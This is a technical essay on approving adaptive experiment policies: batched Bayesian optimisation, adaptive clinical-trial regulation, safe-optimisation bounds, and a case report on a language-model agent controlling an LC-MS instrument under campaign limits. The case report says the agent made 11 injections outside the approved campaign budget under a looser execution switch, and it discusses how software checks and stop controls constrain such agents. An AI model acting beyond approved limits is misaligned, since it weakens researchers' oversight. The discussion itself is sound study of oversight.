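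| 2 | 2/3 | 15.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 8.3 | 35 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 7.7 | 32 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second and third batches. For a campaign of 60, going from three batches to unlimited adaptation lowers the figure only from 10.4 to 7.7.

More batches help when one option is clearly better than the rest, because a fully adaptive search would find it quickly and stop spending trials on the others. For $T$ experiments in $M$ batches, the penalty in this case is about $T^{1/M}$, so a 60-experiment campaign has a penalty of about 3.9 with three batches and 2.3 with five. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that a number of batches proportional to $\log T$ is enough here, and that adding more can reduce the regret only by a constant factor.

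Gao and colleagues also found that deciding the timing of each batch as results come in is hardly better than following the best schedule fixed in advance. Scientists could therefore set dates for the reviews in a laboratory campaign before it starts.

These results treat each option separately, as if a yield at 75 °C gave no hint about 76 °C. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, proved a similar result for Gaussian processes. Within a batch, their method repeatedly chooses the most uncertain recipe, which it can do without any results. After the batch, it discards every recipe whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower confidence bound, since such a recipe cannot be the best if the bounds hold. The next batch explores whatever remains. Each batch size follows from the one before:

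$$N_i=\left\lceil\sqrt{T\,N_{i-1}}\,\right\rceil,\qquad N_0=1$$

With a budget of 60 experiments, this gives batches of 8, 22 and 30, so the chemist would sign three times. Even a billion experiments would need no more than six batches, and regret would grow at nearly the slowest rate any method can achieve.

The first batch is small because the software has no results to guide its choices. With a few equal batches, it would have to choose a large share of the experiments this way. In simulations with 1,000 experiments on two invented landscapes, equal batches did much worse than growing ones, although the gap shrank as the number of batches rose. Using three, four or six growing batches often gave similar results, with somewhat higher regret for fewer batches. A fully sequential method had the lowest regret, but on one landscape its results varied a lot between runs because it sometimes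 settled too early on the wrong place.

Batches that grow in size also fit the chemist's working day. If the chemist approves 7 recipes in the morning, 22 that evening and 31 the following afternoon, the robot that takes one hour per recipe finishes at 22:30 on day 3, slightly earlier than it would with six smaller batches.

Batching has the greatest advantage when results are slow. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a health study in which each outcome takes six months. Three batches would take a year and a half, while a standard adaptive method could need 56 batches, or 28 years. In their simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and Gaussian outcomes, their five-batch policy had lower regret than the adaptive method, which used about 50 batches. The adaptive method had lower regret in most other settings.

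### What the bounds leave out

These theorems describe how regret grows as the number of experiments becomes large, and they ignore multipliers that could matter more in a campaign of 60. Desautels and colleagues prove that batches increase regret by only a constant factor, whatever the batch size, after enough initial experiments. For one common type of Gaussian process with $d$ variables, that factor is

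$$e^{(2d/e)^d}$$

which is about 9 for two variables and more than $10^{32}$ for the chemist's four. Nothing in their tests comes anywhere near such a loss, so the bound must be very loose. But then it gives the chemist no assurance either, and the case for batches in a four-variable campaign has to rest on the tests.

Another easily overlooked drawback is the initial experiments, which are spread over the most uncertain recipes without using any results. Li and Scarlett point out that the total can be prohibitively large once these experiments count towards the regret. They might be a small share of a budget of 1,000 experiments but could use up most of a budget of 60.

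A wrong model is a more serious problem. The proofs assume that the software starts with the correct value for how quickly yields change from one recipe to another. In practice it estimates this value from the data, and Kandasamy and colleagues re-estimated it only every 25 experiments, which would mean twice in the chemist's campaign. The Kriging believer shows what can happen when the estimate is bad and no results arrive to correct it. Frequent results are therefore most valuable early in a campaign on unfamiliar chemistry, which is another reason to keep the first batch small.

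The theorems also assume that measurement errors are small and scattered around the true yield. A 0% reading caused by a blocked needle violates this assumption. Large batches can help a little if they contain repeats, because an average is less sensitive to one extreme value. Perchet and colleagues found that their batched policies did much better than the adaptive method when outcomes included frequent extremes.

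The bounds are too pessimistic for a laboratory in one respect. Most of them add up the shortfall of every experiment, which makes sense when each experiment treats a patient. A chemist mainly wants the best recipe at the end and does not mind a poor yield that improves the model. The argument against equal batches depends heavily on counting those poor yields as losses, so it is weaker for chemistry experiments than for clinical trials.

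The tests by Desautels and colleagues come closer to laboratory conditions, and they suggest that moderate batches perform almost as well as sequential selection. With batches of ten on simulated functions, GP-BUCB fell behind the sequential method during the first batch, when it had no results, and was comparable from then on. It also caught up in tests on stored measurements of how strongly peptides bind to an immune-system molecule. Batches did better on measurements from rats with spinal injuries, where the aim was to find the best of 116 electrode pairs. The sequential method found the best pair within 200 trials in only 18 of 100 runs, while GP-BUCB succeeded in about 40, because choosing its first batch without any results made it search more widely. This is more a reason to avoid searching too narrowly than a reason to withhold results, since a sequential method with a larger κ might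 have done as well.

### When a waiting proposal should expire

The same methods apply to a proposal under review. The software should count it as pending so that the next proposal does not duplicate it. Januševskis and Le Riche, in *Parallel Expected Improvements for Global Optimization*, formulate a version of expected improvement for asynchronous work. A natural score for a new recipe is how much it adds to the joint expected improvement of the experiments already pending. In the example, with B waiting for a signature, A adds 1.6 and B2 only 0.3.

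The laboratory also needs to limit how many proposals can await review at once, because the guarantee for GP-BUCB, which covers both batches and delayed results, holds only if the number of missing results never exceeds a fixed maximum. Unlike a running experiment, a proposal under review may never produce a result. If the reviewer rejects it, the software has to restore the uncertainty it had removed in anticipation of the result.

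A waiting proposal can also become outdated, like the recipes in the overnight stock. Suppose A is under review when B's result comes in. If B yields 55%, the best yield is still 70% and A's expected improvement is still 2.2. If B yields 81%, A would have to beat 81%, but its predicted yield is 72% with a standard deviation of 2. Its expected improvement falls almost to zero, while B2's is 0.7. The chemist may then be spending five minutes reviewing a recipe that should no longer be run.

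A proposal's expiry should therefore depend more on new results than on its age. A proposal that waited all weekend while the robot stood idle is still the best choice unless the reagents have degraded, but an hour-old proposal may be obsolete if four instruments have produced results since. A workable rule is to rescore every waiting proposal after each result and withdraw any that scores less than, say, half as much as the best new candidate. The right fraction depends on the resources the experiment uses compared with another review. If the fraction is too high, proposals will keep changing while the chemist is reading them.

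A replacement experiment needs its own approval unless the chemist has already approved the range it comes from. One faulty measurement of 81% could clear the whole queue, so the software should propose repeating a surprising experiment before it withdraws the others.

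## Regulatory practice: approving an adaptive rule in clinical trials

A chemist who approves a rule for choosing recipes, rather than a fixed list, has to accept every recipe the rule could choose, including the many that will never run.

### What the signature certifies

Let $S$ be the set of acceptable experiments. A chemist who approves a list of $n$ recipes certifies that

$$\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}\subseteq S$$

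An adaptive policy $\pi$ chooses each recipe from the earlier recipes and their results:

$$x_{t+1}=\pi(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_t,y_t)$$

Let $R(\pi)$ be the set of recipes that the policy $\pi$ would choose after some possible sequence of results. A chemist who approves the policy certifies that $R(\pi)\subseteq S$.

Suppose the next campaign has six variables with five settings each and a budget of 100 experiments. There are $5^6$, or 15,625, possible recipes, and the campaign will leave at least 15,525 of them untested. At five minutes per recipe, the chemist could review a list of 100 in a little over eight hours, but reviewing all 15,625 would take about 163 working days.

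Working out $R(\pi)$ exactly is no easier. In practice the chemist approves campaign limits $A$, a larger but simpler set that contains everything the software is able to choose:

$$R(\pi)\subseteq A\subseteq S$$

The control software guarantees the first part by rejecting any recipe outside $A$, and the chemist judges the second. This is manageable because one sentence can cover many recipes. If the temperatures are 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 °C and acetonitrile is one of five solvents, "no acetonitrile above 80 °C" rules out 1,250 recipes.

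If the chemist leaves that sentence out of the limits, a random selection of 100 recipes would include about eight of the dangerous ones. But the software favors recipes with high yields, so if yields rise with temperature, it will concentrate on hot reactions and may run far more than eight. A single omission from the limits can therefore lead to a whole series of bad experiments, while a mistake on a list of experiments leads to only one.

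Limits address harm, but a policy can stay within them and still stop too early or run 90 experiments on variations of a mediocre recipe. To judge whether a campaign is likely to be good, the chemist needs to know how the policy usually performs. Regulators of clinical trials have the most developed practice for finding this out.

### How drug regulators approve a rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trials in which the sponsor, usually a drug company, plans to change the design as results arrive. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) gives several examples, including a head-injury drug trial that grew from 400 to 450 patients after a planned check and a vaccine trial that tested three doses and kept one for its second stage.

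FDA expects the sponsor to settle the details before the trial begins, including the number and timing of the interim analyses (examinations of the data while the trial is running), what may change, the algorithm that decides the change, and the statistical methods. The sponsor should also name the software, and may have to submit the code if it is custom-made. After that, FDA generally takes no part in the planned decisions, but it expects sponsors to report unplanned changes. It strongly discourages them from changing a trial because of an unplanned look at the results unless they have met with the agency first.

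The main reason for this planning is that each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing and the sponsor tests it at the halfway point and again at the end, accepting a 2.5% risk of a false positive each time, the overall risk is about 4%. The O'Brien–Fleming method brings the risk back to 2.5% by requiring much stronger evidence early on, with a threshold of about 0.26% at halfway and 2.4% at the end. If the drug does work, FDA estimates that one such interim analysis reduces the size of the trial by roughly 15% on average. PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, had three planned interim analyses and stopped after the third, when the results crossed the planned boundary for overwhelming benefit.

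FDA's guidance is final but not binding. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug regulation across countries, endorsed its own draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), on 25 June 2025. In *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic lists 30 November 2025 as the deadline for comments. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that ICH's Assembly adopted one final guideline at its June 2026 meeting, an annex on good clinical practice, and does not mention E20. The Assembly was not due to meet again until 17 and 18 November 2026, so E20 was apparently still a draft in early October.

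ICH follows much the same principles as FDA but wants sponsors to keep adaptations few and simple in confirmatory trials, the late trials meant to prove that a drug works. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies object to the extra work, arguing that sponsors would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a fixed one. A laboratory that moves from single approvals to campaign approval likewise has more work at the start, because it makes fewer decisions but takes longer over the first.

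### Simulating how often a rule goes wrong

A trial's operating characteristics describe how its design performs under a range of assumptions. They include the chance of a false positive, the chance of detecting a real effect, the average number of patients and the bias in the estimated benefit. Statisticians can derive them mathematically for simple designs, but for complicated ones they simulate the trial thousands of times under each set of assumptions and count the errors.

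FDA gives the example of a cancer drug whose sponsor measures deaths within two years. To estimate false positives, the sponsor assumes that the drug has no effect and simulates the trial with death rates of 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99% in both groups. With 100,000 simulated trials per rate, the estimated false-positive risk is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. If the risk stays below 2.5% at every rate, FDA might accept that the design controls false positives for death rates between 75 and 99%. If only half of the untreated patients in the real trial die, the sponsor has to run more simulations, because the approved ones did not cover a death rate that low.

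A chemist can treat a stopping rule the same way. For example, a rule might end a campaign after ten experiments without improvement. The following table gives the probability that this rule ends the campaign before the next improvement, assuming each further experiment has a fixed chance of beating the best yield so far.

| Chance of improvement per experiment | Stop after 10 failures | Stop after 20 failures |
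|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

Stopping after ten failures is a good rule if improvements are common and a bad one if they are rare. Waiting for 20 means running ten extra experiments when nothing better exists. The chemist can't know which row applies but can decide which errors would be acceptable in each, which is a much easier question to answer than whether the rule "looks sensible".

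### Who applies the rule

In most adaptive trials, the people running them should not see how the treatments compare until the end. If doctors learned that a drug was doing badly, they might recruit fewer patients to the trial or make less effort to keep them in it. ICH therefore recommends an independent data monitoring committee, which sees the interim results and tells the sponsor what to do without revealing them. A separate group of statisticians prepares the analyses.

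The committee's job is to carry out the plan, and FDA does not want it to look through the results for other things to change. FDA therefore recommends that the sponsor and the committee go through hypothetical results before the trial and check that everyone would accept what the plan prescribes. A chemist could do this with a few invented campaigns, such as one where the first eight reactions all fail, or one where a faulty detector reports a single yield of 99%.

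The committee can sometimes depart from the plan. ICH describes a trial that will continue with whichever of two doses works better. If the doses are equally effective but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be able to choose the lower. The sponsor can allow for this by choosing statistical methods that remain valid after a departure and listing in advance the reasons that might justify one. Other methods are valid only if everyone follows the rule exactly, and the protocol has to make that clear. A chemist could similarly make the solvent restrictions binding and treat "stop after ten failures" as advice.

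### PREVAIL II: a trial that checked every two patients

PREVAIL II tested ZMapp, a treatment for Ebola, by comparing deaths within 28 days among patients given standard care plus ZMapp and patients given standard care alone. According to FDA, the plan called for an analysis after every two patients to calculate the probability that ZMapp reduced deaths, given the results so far. However, nobody could act on that probability until each group had at least 12 patients.

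Without the minimum, chance results in the first few patients could have stopped the trial. For illustration, this example assumes that every death rate is equally likely beforehand and that the trial stops once the probability that ZMapp lowers the death rate exceeds 97.5%. If the first three patients on standard care die and the first three on ZMapp survive, that probability is already 98.6%. But if ZMapp did nothing and half of all patients died, one trial in 64 would begin that way. With 12 patients per group, five deaths on standard care and two on ZMapp would give a probability of only 90%. If one more patient joined each group, and the one on standard care died while the one on ZMapp survived, it would rise to 95%.

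The plan also allowed larger changes. The trial could add other experimental drugs as new groups, and a drug that proved effective could join or replace standard care in the comparison group. However, nobody could have judged the safety of a new drug before it was named. The FDA wants extensive discussion of trials that test several treatments against a shared comparison group.

| | PREVAIL II | The chemist's campaign |
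|---|---|---|
| Settled once, in the plan | The comparison, deaths within 28 days, the schedule of analyses, the minimum of 12 per group | The objective, ranges, forbidden combinations, budget and stopping rule |
| Could change under the plan | When to stop, which groups to include, what counts as standard care | Which recipe runs next, when to stop |
| Would need a new decision | A different outcome measure, and presumably the safety of each added drug | A new solvent, a wider range, a different objective |

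### Approving a safety limit that the software learns

Some trials raise the dose step by step to find the highest one that patients can tolerate. The FDA warns that a rule that raises the dose too quickly can expose patients to doses a slower rule would have avoided, especially when side effects take time to appear. A chemist can write a similar rule for temperature, such as never going more than 10 °C above the hottest reaction already run safely.

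SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the size of the step depend on the data. It needs a measurable safety quantity, such as the margin between the pressure in a sealed vial and the highest pressure the vial can take. It also needs at least one recipe that the chemist already knows is safe. From the measurements so far, a Gaussian process predicts the margin for every other recipe, and the software may run a recipe only if

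$$\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge 0$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted margin, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\beta$ the degree of caution. Results from permitted recipes make the predictions nearby more certain, so the permitted region can grow. The chemist approves the pressure limit and the method, and the software works out which temperatures they allow.

The guarantee depends on choosing $\beta$ correctly, which requires someone to supply $B$, an upper bound on the function's "RKHS norm". This norm is large if the margin takes large values or changes sharply from one recipe to the next. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) sets out the simplest case. If measurements are exact and the norm is no larger than $B$, then with $\beta=B$ the software will never run an unsafe experiment.

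Suppose a reaction at 60 °C leaves a margin of 3 bar. The model starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 bar, and treats temperatures within about 15 °C of each other as similar. At 70 °C it predicts a margin of 2.4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.6 bar.

| Assumed bound $B$ | Hottest permitted next reaction |
|---|---|
| 4 | 70 °C |
| 8 | 65 °C |
| 40 | 61 °C |

The data are the same in all three rows. If the true norm is 8 and the chemist approves a value of 4, a reaction at 70 °C may be unsafe even though the software permits it. If the chemist approves 40 as a precaution, the search can move only one degree at first, so with a heater that changes in steps of 5 °C it would never leave 60 °C.

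Both failures occur in practice. In a simulation for *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a SafeOpt-type method with a permitted failure rate of 1% and a wrong bound failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, or about 13%. The paper also warns that an overly cautious bound can stop the search from exploring further. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds no way to derive the bound from ordinary engineering knowledge and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such methods are safe in practice. This is a serious objection to using SafeOpt for approval, because the chemist would be signing off on a bound that no one knows how to check.

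Researchers have tried to avoid having to specify the norm in advance. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data, though it still assumes that the model can represent the function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its method is safe with high probability. LosBO instead relies for safety on a limit to how steeply the function can change. This limit suits a chemist much better, because someone who knows the solvent can say that the margin shrinks by at most 0.2 bar per degree. A 3 bar margin at 60 °C is then enough to permit 75 °C.

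None of these methods helps with hazards that the instruments do not measure or that appear too late to stop the next experiment. They also work poorly for choices with no natural distance between them, such as solvents. A safe reaction at 60 °C is evidence about the same reaction at 65 °C, but a safe reaction in water is little evidence about the same reaction in ether. The chemist still needs fixed limits for those cases.

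### How far the comparison with trials holds

The strictest trial rules exist because patients bear the risk and a false positive can put a useless drug on the market. In the chemist's campaign, a false positive usually just uses up a few more vials, but it can still mislead. Suppose 60 recipes all have a true yield of 70% and the measurement error has a standard deviation of three points. The best reading will be about 77% on average, so the recipe that produced it will seem seven points better than it is. ICH warns about the same bias in trials that pick the best of several treatments. A laboratory can correct it with little extra work by repeating the best recipes, as the Liverpool team did in its tenth batch.

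Exploratory trials, the early ones that look for a suitable dose or group of patients, are therefore a better comparison than confirmatory ones. Because later trials will usually check the findings, ICH allows the plan for an exploratory trial to describe general principles for changes without giving the exact rule. It also lets the sponsor's own specialists take a larger part in interim decisions. A chemist who sets the objective and the limits, watches the results and adjusts the search works in much the same way.

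Much of the secrecy around interim results also has no purpose in a chemistry laboratory, which has no patients who might drop out if they heard that the trial was going badly. But one problem that ICH describes also applies to laboratories. Some trials assign more patients to whichever treatment is ahead. If patients who join later happen to be healthier, that treatment gets more of them and looks better than it is. Likewise, if a detector's readings drift upwards while the software concentrates on one region, the drift will look like progress. ICH suggests changing the allocation only once or a few times, with a statistical test that accounts for the separate stages. A laboratory could also run the same reference recipe in every batch, which would expose the drift.

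The harder difference to overcome is in simulating outcomes. A trial statistician can often describe the outcome with one or two numbers, such as the death rate in each group, and cover the plausible values with a grid. The chemist would have to simulate a yield for each of 15,625 recipes, when the campaign is meant to discover how yield varies across them. Simulated campaigns can still reveal that a policy is bad, for example if it gets stuck on easy problems, but they are much weaker evidence that a policy is good. A laboratory that has already run several similar campaigns can build simulations from its own data, so it has a better case for approving a policy than a laboratory starting on new chemistry.

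### Language-model agents

Bayesian optimisation easily meets the FDA's demand for unambiguous procedures. Anyone with the code, settings, random seed and results so far can work out the next recipe. A language-model agent has no such rule to read, and the same input may produce different choices. The chemist has to assume that the agent could choose anything within the limits, so $R(\pi)$ is effectively all of $A$.

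One can reasonably argue that the chemist doesn't need the rule itself to approve such an agent, but the safeguards behind this argument replace only part of what a trial sponsor has to provide. The limits prevent unacceptable experiments. A replay test, such as the one Liu and colleagues ran in Toronto, checks the agent's choices against recorded data. Version locking keeps the model, instructions and tools the same between the test and the campaign. Together, these safeguards make a stronger case for approval than the limits alone.

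Replay tests are limited by their size. If an agent makes no bad choices in 300 independent test decisions, the chemist can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar decisions is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a campaign of 100 decisions would still have a 63% chance of at least one bad choice. Replay tests are also limited because old records contain results only for recipes that somebody ran. If the agent picks a different recipe, there is no result to feed back, and the test cannot show what the agent would have done next. A test on a complete grid of stored measurements avoids this problem, but few laboratories have such a grid for the chemistry they are about to explore.

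Version locking keeps the agent the same, but after 30 new results it may face evidence unlike anything in the replay test. If an outside company hosts the model, the laboratory also depends on that company to keep the version available and unchanged. Whenever the laboratory corrects a fault in the agent's instructions, it has to repeat the testing on the new version.

Even with all three measures, an agent can waste the budget on safe but pointless experiments or pursue a badly chosen objective. The chemist can recover more of the missing specification by having the agent write a fixed policy before the campaign, which ordinary software then carries out. The chemist can simulate that policy and knows that it will not change halfway through. However, the agent can no longer respond to events the policy does not cover unless the chemist approves a revised one.

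## A detailed case report: one approval for a chemistry campaign in Toronto

Liu and colleagues relied on campaign limits to control an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in their Toronto laboratory. In November 2026 they published the log, the approval screen and the agent's instructions along with the chemistry.

### A plate of 28 wells

The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine to make a dye called 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. It needs an oxidant, and the team wanted to know which one works best and how much to use. The agent proposed a plate, and chemists reviewed it. Rows A to F held six oxidant systems, including hydrogen peroxide, potassium permanganate and two mixtures based on hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach). Columns 1 to 4 held rising doses, from 0.5 to 4 molecules of oxidant per molecule of p-toluidine. Four control wells brought the total to 28 wells.

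People pipetted the reactions by hand, let them run for 16 hours, then stopped and filtered them and loaded the plate. The agent then chose which well to measure next by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass. Each measurement, or injection, took roughly 15 minutes and used 0.2 µL of liquid, so a bad choice wasted little time and almost no material. The study is evidence about approving many measurements at once, not many reactions, which would carry more risk.

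### What the researcher approved

The researcher described the task in a chat window, and the agent turned the message into a proposed campaign. The software displayed the proposal as a card with Approve and Deny buttons. The card showed the wells the agent could measure, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the instrument method. The approved plan also fixed the metric and the injection volume. Before showing the card, the software checked that the instrument could run the method, so the researcher did not have to. If the researcher pressed Deny, the plan stayed a draft and the agent could revise it.

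The objective and metric mattered most. The hypochlorite mixtures used up nearly all the p-toluidine but produced far less dye than permanganate did. If the researcher had approved a campaign to find the well that consumed the most starting material, the ranking would have been wrong even though every injection would have looked sensible.

A separate switch, labelled "Agent execution", let the agent act on the instrument and submit single injections outside any campaign. The agent submitted 11 of its 31 injections this way before the researcher approved the card, apparently under the switch alone. The instrument's own checks still applied to these injections, but the campaign's budget did not, so turning on the switch was also an approval, and in that respect a looser one than the card.

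The researcher also had two ways to halt the work. "Stop" cancels whatever the agent is doing. Until someone releases it, the emergency stop blocks new injections and prevents new results from restarting the agent. Neither interrupts an injection that is already running. Nobody used either control during the campaign, so the log contains no evidence of whether they work in an emergency.

### From request to injection

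Suppose the agent asks to measure well E2. Software on the laboratory server checks that no emergency stop is active, that the campaign is active, and that E2 is an approved well and not already in the queue. It also checks that injections remain in the budget and that the method matches the approved one. The server then confirms that the agent has access to this project and that sample E2 exists, and opens a measurement record.

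The request next goes to a program on the computer that controls the instrument. This program reserves the instrument, compares the method with its own list of allowed methods, and checks the queue and the state of the hardware. It then submits the job and immediately checks whether the run has started. A failure at any stage produces an error message that the agent can use to correct its request.

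When a measurement finishes, a background program copies the data into the project and starts a new turn for the agent. The agent rereads the saved records each turn instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so the campaign can continue after a restart. It interprets the new data, records a result, and then picks another well, repeats one or ends the campaign.

These operational checks can block an unapproved well but cannot detect whether the contents of an approved one are dangerous. This limitation mattered little here because the reactions had finished before the agent started. If the agent had also mixed the reagents, the laboratory would have relied much more on the person approving the limits to spot a hazardous combination. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate hazard assessment before that approval.

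### What the log recorded

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, for tasks such as loading files, finding peaks and submitting wells. The software rejected or deferred 12 of the calls.

| Reason | Requests | Where the software stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
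| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

Half of the refusals stopped the agent from duplicating its own requests. Software is well suited to catching duplicates, which look reasonable to a person who doesn't remember what is in the queue. When the agent found the execution switch off, it posted its request in the project room and the researcher turned the switch on.

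The table contains no request for a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection beyond the budget. The limits held, but the agent doesn't seem to have tested them. The log is therefore good evidence that the software managed the queue, but only weak evidence of what would happen if an agent persistently tried to exceed its authority.

All 12 refusals and all three of the researcher's control actions came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results over 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. If each well had needed separate approval, someone would have had to be there to sign before each of those 13 could start.

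A fixed list would also have avoided most of that waiting. By then the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, and only 16 remained. The instrument's queue holds 20 runs, so a person could have approved all 16 at once and left. The agent used 20 injections in the campaign, one for each of those 16 wells and four more on wells B2, E2 and F2, and only the extra four clearly depended on earlier results. The long unattended stretch shows that one approval can keep an instrument working, but it provides little evidence about the value of letting software adapt.

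The agent did catch some faults. It flagged wells B2 and C4 as probable failed transfers, and neither ever gave usable data. It also marked F2 as a poor sample. Permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and its highest dose, in well E4, gave the most dye. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a separately made sample of the dye confirmed it. Liu and colleagues also integrated the peaks in the instrument maker's software and again found the most dye in E4, by a wide margin.

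The agent had no way to resolve one odd result in the permanganate row. With E4 set at 100, the four doses gave 30, 78, 27 and 100. Both analyses of the data show the dip at the third dose, so it was probably in the sample. It could be real chemistry or a pipetting error, and one well per condition is not enough to tell which. The approved limits let the agent remeasure a well but not repeat the reaction, and remeasuring a badly prepared well would show the same dip.

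### A limit that changed after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The new limit was entered directly in the campaign record, without a new card or a second approval.

The change did no damage. The researcher had the authority to make it, and extra injections were inexpensive. But the software compares each request with the campaign record, not with the card the researcher saw. If someone had typed 300 by mistake, every check would have enforced 300. A later reader who relied on the card would also get the limit wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A second card showing the old and new limits side by side would have closed it.

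The amendment also changed the campaign's purpose. The original plan let the agent decide which wells were worth measuring, but after the change it could choose only the order and the repeats. The card matched what the researcher wanted for only about 20 minutes, which is a warning for anyone who expects a single approval to last a whole campaign. People change their minds when they see results, and if the system makes them revise the plan outside the approval step, its records become less reliable.

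The higher limit was almost unnecessary, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, the number first approved. The researcher later asked for B2 and C4 again, which would have taken it past 20, but the B2 request failed because the instrument was busy, and the log shows no further injection of C4. Another 12 injections, the 11 early ones and a solvent blank, fell outside the campaign, so the instrument made 32 injections for this plate, more than either limit. A budget limits only the injections that count towards it, so the person approving it should ask which ones count.

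### Replaying the plate with smaller budgets

Because the physical campaign measured every well, it could not show whether the agent makes good choices when it has to leave some out. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated instrument. The agent worked as before, but the simulator returned the stored file for each well the agent selected. They ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections and counted a campaign as a success if the agent named E4 as the best well. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that a random selection of the same size would include E4.

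| Budget | Campaigns | Successes | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. All 14 campaigns with eight or more injections succeeded. Random selection would do as well only about once in 6,500 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation, even with so few repeats.

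Random selection is a weak baseline, though. A simple rule would be to measure one dose of every oxidant, then the other three doses of whichever oxidant did best. On this plate, permanganate leads at every dose, so the rule always finds E4 within nine injections. If the starting dose and the order of wells are random, it takes 6.9 injections on average. The agent also had to measure a control, so the two perform about equally well. The rule benefits from hindsight, since nobody could be sure beforehand that one oxidant would lead at every dose. Still, a chemist can read the whole rule before approving it, which is an advantage over an agent that does no better.

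The replays also can't separate learning from prior knowledge. The agent knew which oxidant was in each well and may have expected permanganate to do well. *La Agente Óptima*, by Müller and colleagues, cites a study by Gupta and others in which agents performed essentially as well when the researchers randomly shuffled the measured outcomes. This suggests that those agents hardly used the results. The same test on the Toronto plate would show how much its agent relied on the measured outcomes.

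In every campaign with 12 or more injections, the agent recovered the full ranking of the six oxidants. The second-, third- and fourth-ranked oxidants differed by about as much as the measurement error, so their order means little. The agent could still reproduce that order because the simulator returns the same file every time, with the original errors included.

Liu and colleagues tested one model on one plate and did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, using the same model on a robot that mixes food dyes to match a target. They hid the nature of the task so that the agent could not rely on knowledge of colour. The agent matched three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures, while Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and did not match the third within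 48. But each method had only one run per target, and Bayesian optimisation chose its first 12 mixtures at random.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairer replay. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of six sets of reactions, which had stored results for every combination of ingredients. The better language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single objective. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, which required a trade-off between two products, and the researchers still recommend it for unfamiliar chemistry. On one set, random choice did almost as well as any other method, so a high success rate there would have proved very little.

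### Why the budget also shapes the search

In the one replay with a budget of 28, enough to measure everything, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and reached E4 only on its 21st injection. E4 is the 20th well counting row by row, so its position largely explains the delay. If the team had put permanganate in row A, the same search would have found the best well almost at once.

This may not have been a mistake. If the agent is going to measure every well, the order doesn't affect what it learns. The instructions also asked for the best dose of each oxidant and a ranking of all six, which favours broad coverage, although the success score counted only E4. But the instructions also told the agent to minimise injections and skip wells whose outcome was already clear. With a large budget, the agent seems to have given that instruction less weight.

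Budgets affect ideal searches too. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, study how to find as many successful candidates, or hits, as possible with a fixed number of tests. Their method scores a candidate $x$ roughly as

$$p(x)+\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sum of the } k \text{ highest remaining probabilities after testing } x\right]$$

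where $p(x)$ is the chance that $x$ is a hit and $k$ is the number of tests left afterwards. The second term rewards exploration, and it shrinks as the budget runs out.

Suppose well P has a 50% chance of being a hit but gives no information about other wells. Well Q has a 20% chance, but if it is a hit, so are five similar wells. Many other wells each have a 30% chance. With one test left, P is the best choice. With six left, starting with P gives an expected 2.0 hits, while starting with Q gives about 2.6. The person who sets the budget can therefore change which experiment is run first, even when the objective and the data stay the same.

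An agent can respond to a budget only if it knows what the budget is. The Toronto agent could see how many injections remained. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents with and without a running count. Without one, raising the limit from 30 searches to 100 increased the average number used only from 13.8 to 14.2. With a running count and a limit of 10, the agent answered about as many questions correctly as it had with a limit of 100 and no count. These were older models on a very different task, but the results show that a larger approved budget does not automatically produce a wider search.

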